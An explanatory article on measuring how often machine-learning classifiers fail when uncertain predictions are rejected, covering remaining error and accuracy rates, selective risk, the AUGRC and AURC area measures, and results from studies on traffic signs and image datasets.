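# Measuring how often a machine-learning component fails: remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate

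## What does it mean to measure a component's failure rate directly?

The remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate measure how well a machine-learning component works when the system around it can reject its less confident outputs. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the component is confident and wrong. The remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is confident and right. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (Fraunhofer IKS) in Munich named both rates in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020). Engineers use the rates as evidence that a component fails rarely enough for people to depend on it. The underlying method, running something many times and counting the failures, is much older than machine learning.

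### A classifier, its confidence score and the fallback

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one for traffic signs, developers collect photographs, label each one with its class, and adjust a neural network's parameters until its outputs match most of the labels. They don't write rules for what each sign looks like. One dataset in the Henne study, a public collection of German traffic signs, has 43 classes.

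For each image, the network computes one number per class. In the last step, the softmax function rescales these numbers so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest number. That number is also the simplest confidence score, which is a number that comes with each prediction and should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Softmax scores of deep networks tend to be too high, so Henne and colleagues compared them with four other ways of computing a score.

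The designers of the system then choose a threshold, say 0.9. A prediction with a score at or above the threshold is "certain", and the system acts on it. A prediction with a lower score is "uncertain", and the system rejects it and uses a fallback, such as slowing down or asking a person to take over. Suppose a network labels a pedestrian as a static object. If the score is high, the car may drive on, but a low score triggers the fallback, and the car can still avoid a collision. A certain prediction can be wrong, because "certain" means only that the score reached the threshold.

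### The safety contract

In the pedestrian example, the car is in danger even though the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards of this kind in road vehicles, where certain conditions on the road can expose the limits of a function even when the system has no faults. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

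With a fault, an engineer can look for the broken part. With a limit of the function, someone first has to state what the function should achieve and under which conditions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, does this with a safety contract, which he and four co-authors had put forward in 2019:

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here *I* is the set of all possible inputs, *i* is one of them, and *M(i)* is the component's output for that input. *A* stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system, and *G* for the guarantees about the output. The formula means that for every input that meets the assumptions, the output must satisfy the guarantees. The assumptions might be daylight and a clean lens. An example of a guarantee is that the component locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres (Burton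 and Herd, 2023, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*).

The contract guarantees nothing about inputs that violate the assumptions. If *A* includes daylight, a pedestrian missed at night is not counted as a failure of the component, and some other part of the system has to keep the component from operating at night. Burton points out that a guarantee such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test until someone has specified what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the component must detect one, and how many wrong images in a row the car can tolerate.

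No realistic network satisfies such a contract for every input, so Burton replaces "every" with a probability. Let *P(i)* be the probability that *i* is the next input in actual use. The function *P* is the operating distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile. The component is then acceptably safe if

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

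The denominator is the probability that an input meets the assumptions, and the numerator is the probability that it meets them and the output satisfies the guarantees. A failure on a common kind of input therefore counts more than a failure on a rare one. *AC* is the acceptance criterion, which here is a minimum success probability, so an *AC* of 0.9999 allows one failure in 10,000 inputs. ISO uses the term more broadly to include accident rates taken from traffic statistics and qualitative judgements.

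*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines nearly the same quantity in terms of failure. Its "probability of misclassification per random input" is the chance that a classifier gets the next input wrong when that input comes from the operating distribution. It is also the share of inputs the classifier would get wrong over an endless run of independent inputs from that distribution.

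### Counting failures as a stand-in

Nobody can compute the weighted expression for a car in traffic, because nobody knows *P* for every image a camera might produce. What testers can do is collect inputs that meet the assumptions, run the component on them and count. This gives the measured failure rate:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{number of test inputs on which the output violates } G}{\text{number of test inputs}}$$

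The tester then checks whether 1 − λ reaches *AC*. The formula no longer includes the operating distribution, because every test input counts equally. Burton explicitly assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so that λ can stand in for the weighted quantity. Testers can also justify the count by drawing their inputs at random from actual use. Each situation then tends to appear in the sample about as often as it does in use, so λ equals the true failure rate on average.

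The measured failure rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. Suppose a test set holds 5,000 images taken in clear weather and 5,000 taken in heavy rain. The component fails on 5 of the clear images (0.1%) and 100 of the rainy ones (2%). Its measured failure rate is 105 in 10,000, or 1.05%, so it narrowly misses an acceptance criterion of 99% accuracy. In a dry region where rain makes up 5% of the images, the weighted failure rate is about 0.2%, and the component passes easily. Where rain makes up 60%, the rate is 1.24%, and it misses the criterion. A later section covers the problem of test sets that differ from actual use.

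The example also shows why some researchers distrust a single figure. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) rewrites the safety contract so that each situation has its own guarantee. It divides the operational domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight situations, each with its own estimated failure probability and uncertainty. The overall figure is the average of the eight estimates, weighted by how often each situation is likely to occur. In a test on an object detector for road scenes, the method exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that one pooled failure rate had hidden. However, the test data must be split among many situations, some of which will have few images.

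An acceptance criterion concerns future use, so a tester needs a number that can be checked now. ISO calls this number the validation target and uses it to argue that the acceptance criterion is met. One example in the standard is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. For an image classifier with an acceptance criterion of 99.99%, the target might be at most 2 failures in 100,000 test images. This is stricter than the criterion because the classifier could do well on a particular set of test images by chance.

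### Direct and indirect evidence

To measure λ, the tester treats the component as a black box, feeding in inputs and checking whether the outputs meet the guarantees. This requires no theory of how the network arrives at its answers. The result is already in the same units as the acceptance criterion.

Indirect evidence concerns another property that should accompany a low failure rate. In a robustness test, testers look for the smallest change to an image that changes the prediction. Reviewers of the training data might check whether it contains enough pedestrians in wheelchairs or at dusk. Either method may reveal a weakness before any failure occurs, and may also show what to repair, which a count of failures alone cannot do. But each requires a further argument that the property is related to the failure rate. Dong and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that outputs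 "dog" for every input. It is perfectly robust, because no change to the image changes the prediction, but it is useless.

Burton lists direct measurement first among four categories of evidence for a safety argument, but thinks it will typically not be enough on its own. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and neural networks' failures are not spread evenly across them, so a sample can miss a whole region where the network does badly. Showing a lower failure rate also requires a more precise estimate. Burton and Herd note that testers may be unable to observe directly whether the guarantees hold and may have to infer it from properties they can measure.

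### Failures per input, per demand and per hour

The rates so far have all been per input, meaning failures divided by images. Engineers who build safety systems for factories and power plants usually count failures per demand or per hour. The Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF describe a demand as a state or event that requires a response from the safety system, for example when the pressure in a tank passes a limit and a valve has to close. If demands come no more than about once a year, the International Electrotechnical Commission calls this low-demand mode, and the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand. For a system that works continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

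These measures were developed for hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the average probability of failure on demand as an average over the time between two tests of the equipment, which makes sense for a valve that can seize up unnoticed and stay stuck until someone tests it. A classifier with fixed parameters does not wear out, and the randomness comes from which input it receives next. For this reason, Dong and colleagues present their misclassification probability as an extension of the older measure to classifiers.

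For a pedestrian detector, the natural demand is an encounter with a pedestrian, which lasts for many images. An error on one image may do no harm if the component is right on the images around it. Burton's own example of an acceptance criterion works this way, requiring the component to detect each pedestrian within a critical range correctly in any sequence of *N* images, and accurately enough for the car to avoid a collision.

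A failure rate that is low per image can be high per hour. If a camera delivers 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a component that fails on one image in a million fails about every 28 hours. For comparison, Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, lists the target figures for the four levels of the general safety standard IEC 61508. For continuous operation, the least strict level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the strictest requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

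The comparison is unfair because most failures on an image are not dangerous failures of the car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) derives vehicle-level failure rates from perception errors, using recordings of traffic on German highways. In that traffic, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted for more than a second and kept the car braking hard. At 10 images a second, this takes more than ten wrong images in a row. For a component that is wrong on 1% of images, the probability of ten errors in a row is 1 in 10^20 if errors are independent, but closer to 1 in 100 if the cause of an error, such as an odd reflection, stays in view for the whole second. Real cases lie somewhere between, and a test set of unrelated photographs can't be used to determine where.

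### Why accuracy is a poor measure of safety

For a classifier, the measure developers report most often is accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) object that accuracy describes a fixed dataset, whereas reliability concerns future inputs in a particular kind of use. This objection applies to any count on a test set, including λ, unless the testers can argue that the set resembles actual use.

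Even with a better test set, accuracy would give every error the same weight. Labelling a red traffic light green may kill someone, while labelling a green light red makes the car stop for no reason. The danger can also depend on distance. According to *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous nearby but harmless far away, and the safety argument should count only the hazardous errors. A partial remedy is to measure the error that matters. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* gives the example of a sign classifier for a highway pilot, where the danger is missing a construction sign. The classifier recognises 470 construction signs and misses 10, so it finds 98% of them, whatever its accuracy on other signs.

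Even that figure doesn't take the confidence score into account. Suppose two pedestrian detectors are each correct on 9,800 of 10,000 test images, and the car falls back whenever the score is below 0.9. The first detector gives 190 of its 200 wrong predictions a score below 0.9, so the car acts on only 10 errors. The second gives only 10 of its wrong predictions a score that low, so the car acts on 190. Both have an accuracy of 98%, but the second is 19 times as likely to lead the car to act on a wrong prediction. Accuracy also includes correct predictions whose scores are too low for the system to use. If all of a detector's scores fell below the threshold, its accuracy could still be 98%, but the car would always be in fallback.

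The safety contract can take the score into account through the choice of *G*. If the guarantee is that a prediction is either correct or uncertain, a test input counts as a failure only if the prediction is certain and incorrect. The measured failure rate λ is then the remaining error rate.

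## What are the remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate?

Henne and colleagues compute both rates from one table, which sorts predictions by whether they are correct and whether their scores reach the threshold.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | CC: the system acts on a correct prediction | UC: the system falls back although the prediction was correct |
| **Incorrect** | CI: the system acts on a wrong prediction | UI: the system falls back and avoids the error |

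With *N* test inputs in total, the remaining error rate (RER) and the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) are

$$\text{RER} = \frac{CI}{N}, \qquad \text{RAR} = \frac{CC}{N}, \qquad N = CC + CI + UC + UI$$

Both rates have the same denominator, which includes the rejected inputs. "Remaining" refers to the predictions left after the system filters out the uncertain ones, as Fraunhofer's *How to teach an AI to question itself* explains. A year after the proposal, the literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) listed both rates among the ways to evaluate uncertainty estimates.

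### Counting the four cells

To compute the rates for a given threshold, a tester does the following:

1. Collect *N* test inputs with known correct answers. None of them may have helped to train the classifier or to choose its settings, including the threshold.
2. Run the classifier on each input and record the predicted class and the confidence score.
3. Compare the predicted class with the known answer and mark the prediction correct or incorrect.
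4. Compare the score with the threshold and mark the prediction certain or uncertain.
5. Count the four cells, check that they add up to *N*, and divide CI and CC by *N*.

Some methods output an uncertainty value, where lower is better, so the comparison in step 4 has to be reversed. In Fraunhofer's example, a prediction counts as certain if its uncertainty is below 20%.

Tied scores can also be a problem, because no threshold can separate predictions with the same score. Ties can occur when a confident network's softmax scores round to exactly 1. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) had this problem with detectors of malicious Android apps in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. Where they could, they computed the uncertainty from the network's raw outputs, so that rounding would not erase the order of the predictions.

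Some outputs can be wrong to different degrees. For example, the box an object detector draws around a pedestrian may be slightly off. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) uses the same four cells, but labels outputs "accurate" or "inaccurate" instead of correct or incorrect, and sets a second threshold for how large an error still counts as accurate. Making this threshold stricter can raise the RER even if the detector stays the same.

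### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier is right on 9,800 of 10,000 test inputs, and its designers are comparing thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Certain and incorrect | 20 | 5 |
| Uncertain and correct | 800 | 2,300 |
| Uncertain and incorrect | 180 | 195 |
| **RER** | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| **RAR** | 90.00% | 75.00% |
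| **Coverage** | 90.20% | 75.05% |
| **Selective risk** | 0.22% | 0.07% |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts, and it equals the remaining error rate (RER) plus the remaining accuracy rate (RAR). Selective risk is the share of wrong predictions among the predictions the system treats as certain. It is 20 of 9,020 at the lower threshold and 5 of 7,505 at the higher one.

A stricter threshold only moves predictions from certain to uncertain. The predictions themselves stay the same, so the classifier still makes 200 errors. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 moves 1,515 predictions, of which 15 were wrong. This cuts the RER to a quarter, but the system loses 1,500 correct predictions, or 100 for each error removed. Going from accepting everything to a threshold of 0.9 is a much better trade-off, because it removes 180 errors and loses 800 correct predictions, or fewer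 than five for each error removed.

### Why the RER is not enough on its own

If the designers raise the threshold above the highest score in the test set, no prediction counts as certain, and the RER is zero for any classifier, even one that guesses at random. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, point out that a vehicle whose fallback is to stop would then be very safe but very ineffective. Selective risk does not help, because it is zero divided by zero when no predictions are certain.

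The RAR has the opposite weakness, because it is highest when the system accepts everything, and it then equals the classifier's accuracy. A requirement therefore has to limit both rates, for example an RER of at most 0.15% and an RAR of at least 80%. In the example, the RER is too high at a threshold of 0.9 and the RAR is too low at 0.99, so the designers would have to try thresholds in between.

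The two rates together do not show which inputs the system rejects. A classifier might reach a low RER by giving certain predictions for pedestrians in daylight and rejecting most of those at night. The RAR would fall, but it would fall just as much if the rejected inputs were spread evenly over day and night.

### RER and selective risk

The RER estimates a joint probability, namely the chance that a prediction is wrong *and* the system accepts it. Selective risk estimates a conditional probability, the chance that a prediction is wrong *given* that the system has accepted it. The two are linked by coverage:

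$$\underbrace{P(\text{wrong and certain})}_{\text{RER}} = \underbrace{P(\text{certain})}_{\text{coverage}} \times \underbrace{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{certain})}_{\text{selective risk}}$$

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that can reject inputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the joint quantity the generalized risk. Generalized risk equals the RER if every error counts as 1 and every correct prediction as 0. The definition also allows other values, so that worse mistakes can count for more.

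A system can have a lower RER than another but a higher selective risk. Suppose system A has a coverage of 90% and an RER of 0.9%, while system B has a coverage of 50% and an RER of 0.75%. Out of 10,000 inputs, A acts on 9,000 and is wrong on 90, and B acts on 5,000 and is wrong on 75. B has the lower RER, but its selective risk is 1.5%, compared with 1.0% for A.

An engineer who wants to know how many dangerous errors to expect in the next 10,000 images needs the RER. Selective risk is the right figure for someone who already has an accepted prediction. Traub and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. The cases that the system passed on to a doctor are irrelevant to that question.

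B has the lower RER only because it acts less often. Whether B is safer depends on the fallback, since every rejected input counts as harmless in the RER. B sends 5,000 inputs to the fallback and A sends 1,000. B has 15 fewer errors but 4,000 more fallbacks, so if more than 0.375% of fallbacks cause harm, A is safer overall.

The two measures also respond differently to a higher threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove errors from the certain column, so the RER never rises, but selective risk can. Suppose all 20 certain errors in the earlier example had scores above 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 would then remove only correct predictions, so the RER would stay at 0.2% while selective risk would rise from 0.22% to 0.27%.

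### RER and RAR are not precision and recall

Precision and recall are standard measures for a classifier that looks for one particular class. For pedestrians, precision is the share of "pedestrian" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the classifier finds. The RER and RAR are different measures, although the RER can look like a form of precision that counts errors, and the RAR like a form of recall.

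Suppose the 10,000 inputs of the example consist of 1,000 pedestrians and 9,000 other objects. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier is certain about 865 of the pedestrians, labelling 850 correctly and 15 as something else, and is uncertain about the other 135. It also labels 5 other objects as pedestrians with certainty. Precision is 850 out of 855, or 99.4%. Recall is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%, if the 135 uncertain cases count as missed. The RER is still 0.2%, from the 15 mislabelled pedestrians and the 5 false alarms. The RAR is still 90%, because it counts the 8,150 other objects that the classifier labelled correctly as well as the 850 pedestrians.

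Bloomfield and colleagues call it unhelpful to compare RER and RAR directly with precision and recall, because precision and recall concern one class while RER and RAR concern all of them. Even with only two classes, the option to reject adds a third outcome. The parallel is closer if we treat acceptance as the "yes" answer and correctness as the property to detect. Precision is then CC/(CC + CI), which is 1 minus the selective risk, or 99.8% here. Recall is CC/(CC + UC), or 91.8%. Both differ from the RER and RAR, which divide by all inputs.

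Like accuracy, the RER gives every error the same weight. If the classifier in the pedestrian example missed 5 pedestrians and raised 15 false alarms, the RER would be the same, although the car would be much less likely to hit someone. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models whose errors differ in severity, proves more generally that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage but differ in how harmful their errors are, and that no measure based only on which predictions are right or wrong can distinguish them. With the original numbers, counting only the dangerous errors in CI gives an RER of 0.15% for missed pedestrians.

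### The RAR-against-RER curve

A classifier has a different pair of rates at each threshold. Henne and colleagues computed both rates for 200 thresholds, from 0 upwards in steps of 0.005, and plotted RAR (vertical axis) against RER (horizontal axis). At a threshold of 0 the system accepts everything, so the curve for the example starts at the top right, at an RER of 2% and an RAR of 98%. As the threshold rises, the curve moves down and to the left through (0.2%, 90%) and (0.05%, 75%). It reaches (0, 0) when the system rejects everything.

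The top left corner of the plot is best. A perfect confidence score would rank every correct prediction above every incorrect one, so its curve would run straight up the left edge to an RAR of 98% and then turn right. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, each threshold would reject the same proportion of correct predictions as of incorrect ones, and the curve would be a straight line from (0, 0) to (2%, 98%).

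The slope of the curve is the number of correct predictions the system loses for each error it removes. In the example, the slope is 100 between the thresholds of 0.99 and 0.9, and 4.4 between 0.9 and 0. A very steep left end means that the system loses many correct predictions to remove the last few errors.

The shape of the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, for example, would leave the curve unchanged, because a threshold of 0.81 would accept the same predictions that 0.9 accepted before. A classifier with badly calibrated scores can therefore still have a good curve.

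The RAR cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, whichever confidence score is used. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as a check before comparing confidence scores. If a share *p* of all predictions is correct and the system accepts a share *c*, then at most *p*/*c* of the accepted predictions can be correct. The paper tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and none gave the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. If doctors used only the most confident 10% of these diagnoses, at most 46% of them could be right, and the RER would be at least 5.4%. Improving on these limits at the same coverage would require a more accurate model.

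### The average RER over all coverages

The curves of two confidence scores can cross, so that one is better at low RER and the other at high RAR. For comparing methods in general, Traub and colleagues propose a single number, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). This curve plots the RER against coverage. Since coverage runs from 0 to 1, the area is the average RER over all coverages, and lower is better.

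The AUGRC depends only on accuracy and ranking quality:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here *a* is the accuracy and *q* is the ranking quality, which Traub and colleagues write as AUROC_f. Ranking quality is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

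The formula follows from the RAR-against-RER curve. Coverage is RER plus RAR, so a small step in coverage is a small step in the RER plus a small step in the RAR:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \int \text{RER}\; d(\text{coverage}) = \int \text{RER}\; d\text{RER} + \int \text{RER}\; d\text{RAR}$$

The RER goes from 0 when nothing is accepted to 1 − *a* when everything is accepted, so the integral over the RER is ½(1 − *a*)². The integral over the RAR is the area between the curve and the vertical axis. The curve lies in a rectangle of width 1 − *a* and height *a*. Each point in the rectangle represents a pair of one incorrect and one correct prediction, and it lies below the curve if the correct prediction has the higher score. The area below the curve is therefore a share *q* of the rectangle. The remaining area, between the curve and the vertical axis, is (1 − *q*)*a*(1 − *a*).

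In the example, the thresholds 0.9 and 0.99 divide the predictions into three bands of scores. There are 9,800 × 200 = 1.96 million pairs of a correct and an incorrect prediction. In 1,732,500 of them the correct prediction is in a higher band, and in 204,000 both are in the same band. Counting the same-band pairs as half gives *q* ≈ 0.936, and then

$$\text{AUGRC} \approx 0.064 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.00146$$

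Averaged over all coverages, the component would be certain but wrong on about 15 in 10,000 inputs. At the same accuracy, a perfect ranking would give 2 in 10,000, and random scores would give 100 in 10,000.

The AUGRC is also the probability that, of two randomly drawn inputs, the first is an error and has a higher score than the second, whether or not the second is also an error. Traub and colleagues instead describe it as the probability that either both inputs are errors, or one is an error and has a higher score than the other, which is correct. That probability is twice the AUGRC.

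To compute the AUGRC on a real test set, a tester can sort the *n* predictions from most to least confident and add (*n* − *k* + ½)/*n*² for each error, where *k* is the error's position. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) recommends this version, with tied predictions sharing the average of their positions. A cruder sum without the ½ correction is higher by the error rate divided by 2*n*, a tiny difference that can still reverse a close comparison between two models.

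When several confidence scores are compared on the same classifier, the accuracy is fixed, so the formula implies that the AUGRC ranks the scores in exactly the same order as *q* does. Agreement between the two measures is therefore no extra evidence.

The AUGRC is a poor guide for a system with a fixed threshold. In the example, about three quarters of the area comes from coverages above 90.2%, which a car with a threshold of 0.9 would never use. Traub and colleagues intend the measure for developing and comparing methods, and they suggest computing the area over only part of the range when some coverages are irrelevant to an application.

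### The dispute over the older area measure

Before the AUGRC, the most common summary was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all coverages. Traub and colleagues object that it gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. If the most confident prediction in a test set is wrong and the next two are right, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one prediction, 50% when it accepts two, and 33% when it accepts three, so a single error can raise the average considerably. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the AUGRC as a way to reduce this bias towards low coverage.

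Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that the exact weight of an error in the AURC is −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of predictions whose scores are no higher than that of the error. This weight has no upper limit. In the AUGRC, the weight is *G*. An error in the middle of the ranking therefore has a weight of 0.69 in the AURC and 0.5 in the AUGRC. For an error with a higher score than 99% of predictions, the AURC weight is 4.6 and the AUGRC weight is 0.99.

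A system can have better accuracy and ranking quality than another and still have a worse AURC. For example, two systems each make 20 predictions, sorted from most to least confident. System C is wrong in positions 1, 19 and 20, and system D is wrong in positions 10, 12, 14 and 16.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 85% | 80% |
| Ranking quality *q* (higher is better) | 0.667 | 0.656 |
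| AURC (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.102 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0.075 |

C's AURC is almost twice as high because of the single error in position 1. Traub and colleagues found this kind of reversal on real images, where the most confident "errors" were pictures with ambiguous or wrong labels. A few labelling mistakes in the test set can therefore determine which method has the better AURC.

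Not all researchers have switched to the AUGRC since 2024. Herzog and colleagues considered it for their malware detectors but kept a version of the AURC that subtracts the value for a perfect ranking. They want to emphasise confident errors, because these are still accepted when the threshold is strict. The choice made little difference to their results, since the two measures ranked the detectors in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91). *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas.

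Zhou and colleagues still treat the AURC as the quantity of interest and train networks to minimise it directly. They also discuss the SELE score, which Franc and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler approximation to the AURC. SELE weights each error by its position counted from the least confident prediction, so it is the same as the AUGRC apart from the ½ correction. Zhou and colleagues find it an unreliable estimate of the AURC, as one would expect if the AURC and AUGRC measure different things.

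Herzog and colleagues have a point about safety, since a threshold strict enough to catch the most confident errors would also reject nearly every other prediction. But much of the extra weight in the AURC comes from coverages at which a system would accept only a handful of predictions, and no one would run a car that way. Once the designers fix a threshold, they can read off the RER and RAR there and don't need either area.

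## How much error does rejecting uncertain predictions remove in practice?

In 2020, Henne and colleagues proposed the two rates and measured them for five confidence scores. On the hardest of their three datasets, rejecting uncertain predictions removed about five sixths of the errors, but also about one seventh of the correct predictions. Later experiments show that the result depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy and on how closely the test images resemble the training images.

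### Five confidence scores

The baseline score was the largest softmax output. The other four require changing how the network runs or how its developers train it.

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the softmax outputs. If the prediction depends on which units are off, the average spreads over several classes and the top score falls.

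A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. The score is the largest value in the average of their softmax outputs, so it is low when the networks disagree.

Learned confidence, which DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018, gives the network a second output *c* between 0 and 1, and this output is the score. During training, a low *c* mixes the correct answer *y* into the network's prediction *p*:

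$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y$$

The training procedure scores *p′* instead of *p* and adds a penalty proportional to −log *c*, so lowering *c* reduces the total penalty only on images that the network would otherwise get wrong.

Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax step with outputs that represent the amount of evidence for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. When the total evidence is small, the distribution is wide and confidence is low.

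### The 2020 results

Henne and colleagues trained two networks, a simple one with six layers and VGG16, a deeper standard network. Besides the German traffic signs, they used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as trucks and dogs.

On CIFAR-10, rejection could cut the RER from almost 12% to 2%, but the RAR would drop from about 88% to 75%. The system would lose 13 correct predictions for every 10 errors it avoided, and it would need a fallback for 23% of the images. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, reaching an RER of 2% would have pushed the RAR below 15%.

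On MNIST, the RER fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of RAR. Monte Carlo dropout could lower the RER further, but the RAR then fell by almost 4 percentage points. MNIST's test set has 10,000 images, so these error rates correspond to about 30 errors and fewer than 10. Henne and colleagues warn that methods often differ by only a few predictions on MNIST, and that these differences may reflect how a particular training run turned out.

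The deep ensemble had the best curve on all three datasets. Learned confidence was a strong second on CIFAR-10, where evidential learning did almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout. On the traffic signs, learned confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and softmax performed similarly. Evidential learning is missing from that comparison because neither network performed reasonably well with it.

The comparison between learned confidence and the other methods is not quite fair, because the results for learned confidence come from VGG16, where it worked considerably better, while most of the others come from the small network. Monte Carlo dropout worked worse in VGG16, because its repeated runs there gave almost identical outputs.

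The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The main results used an ensemble of 7 networks and 100 Monte Carlo dropout runs per image, although 5 networks and 10 to 20 runs already worked well. The other three scores need only one run per image, which matters for a car that has to process many images a second.

### Softmax scores in the larger network

Softmax did better than Henne and colleagues expected, but mainly in the small network. VGG16's softmax scores were much less useful for lowering the remaining error rate on CIFAR-10. The two networks had similar accuracy, so VGG16's scores themselves must have been worse.

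VGG16's softmax scores were also more overconfident. This may have contributed to the worse curve because the thresholds went up in steps of 0.005 and stopped at 0.995. If an overconfident network gives many of its errors a score of 0.998, none of these thresholds can reject them, even if most correct predictions score higher. The lack of higher thresholds would also explain why the softmax curve for traffic signs ended earlier than the others. Overconfidence alone cannot explain a worse curve, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores.

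Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), tried to catch such confident errors with a second network, the monitor. They trained it on images that the classifier had not seen, labelling each image by whether the classifier had given the correct class a high enough probability. The monitor decides whether to reject a prediction from the image alone, so it can reject one with a score of 0.99. They compared the monitor with a softmax threshold on the traffic signs and on a dataset of clothing images.

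| | RER | RAR | Correct predictions lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic signs**, no rejection | 9.52% | 90.48% | |
| Softmax threshold of 0.8 | 2.29% | 82.87% | 1.1 |
| Monitor | 2.11% | 53.21% | 5.0 |
| **Clothing**, no rejection | 11.96% | 88.04% | |
| Softmax threshold of 0.9 | 1.94% | 68.98% | 1.9 |
| Monitor | 2.08% | 60.83% | 2.8 |

The monitor caught errors at every level of confidence, as intended. But once the system has accepted a wrong prediction, it makes no difference whether the confidence score was 0.81 or 0.99. Judged by remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate, the plain threshold was much better on the traffic signs and somewhat better on the clothing. The monitor also rejected every image of three sign classes that were rare in the data.

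A better classifier would have done better on traffic signs than either method. Scholz and colleagues mention that other researchers reached an error rate below 1% without rejecting any predictions, using an improved version of the same type of network and better image preparation. That is less than half the RER of either method here.

### Thirteen scores on six datasets

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on a wider range of images, using VGG-13, the larger ResNet-50 and a small network. They mainly wanted to test the AUGRC, which is the average RER over all coverages. On five of the six datasets, the top three confidence scores under the AUGRC differed from those under the older AURC. Both rankings were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so the disagreement comes from the measures and not from chance in the test data.

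The table gives the AUGRC for four of the scores, as the average number of wrong predictions accepted as certain per 1,000 inputs. DeepGamblers trains the network with an extra output for abstaining, and its column shows results for the method combined with Monte Carlo dropout.

| Test images | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | DeepGamblers with dropout | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.38 | 5.56 |
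| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.56 | 4.75 | 4.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 52.5 | 69.6 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 48.0 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| Objects and animals (BREEDS) | 6.86 | 6.89 | 6.31 | 8.24 |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | 8.13 | 5.64 | 3.47 | 24.3 |

DeepGamblers with dropout was the best of 13 scores on three datasets and nearly the best on the tissue samples. Monte Carlo dropout with ordinary training was best on the wildlife images, and it beat plain softmax on every dataset except BREEDS. Two other versions of DeepGamblers were best on CIFAR-10, at 4.09. However, no score beat softmax in every experiment. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to correct overconfidence, did not consistently improve results.

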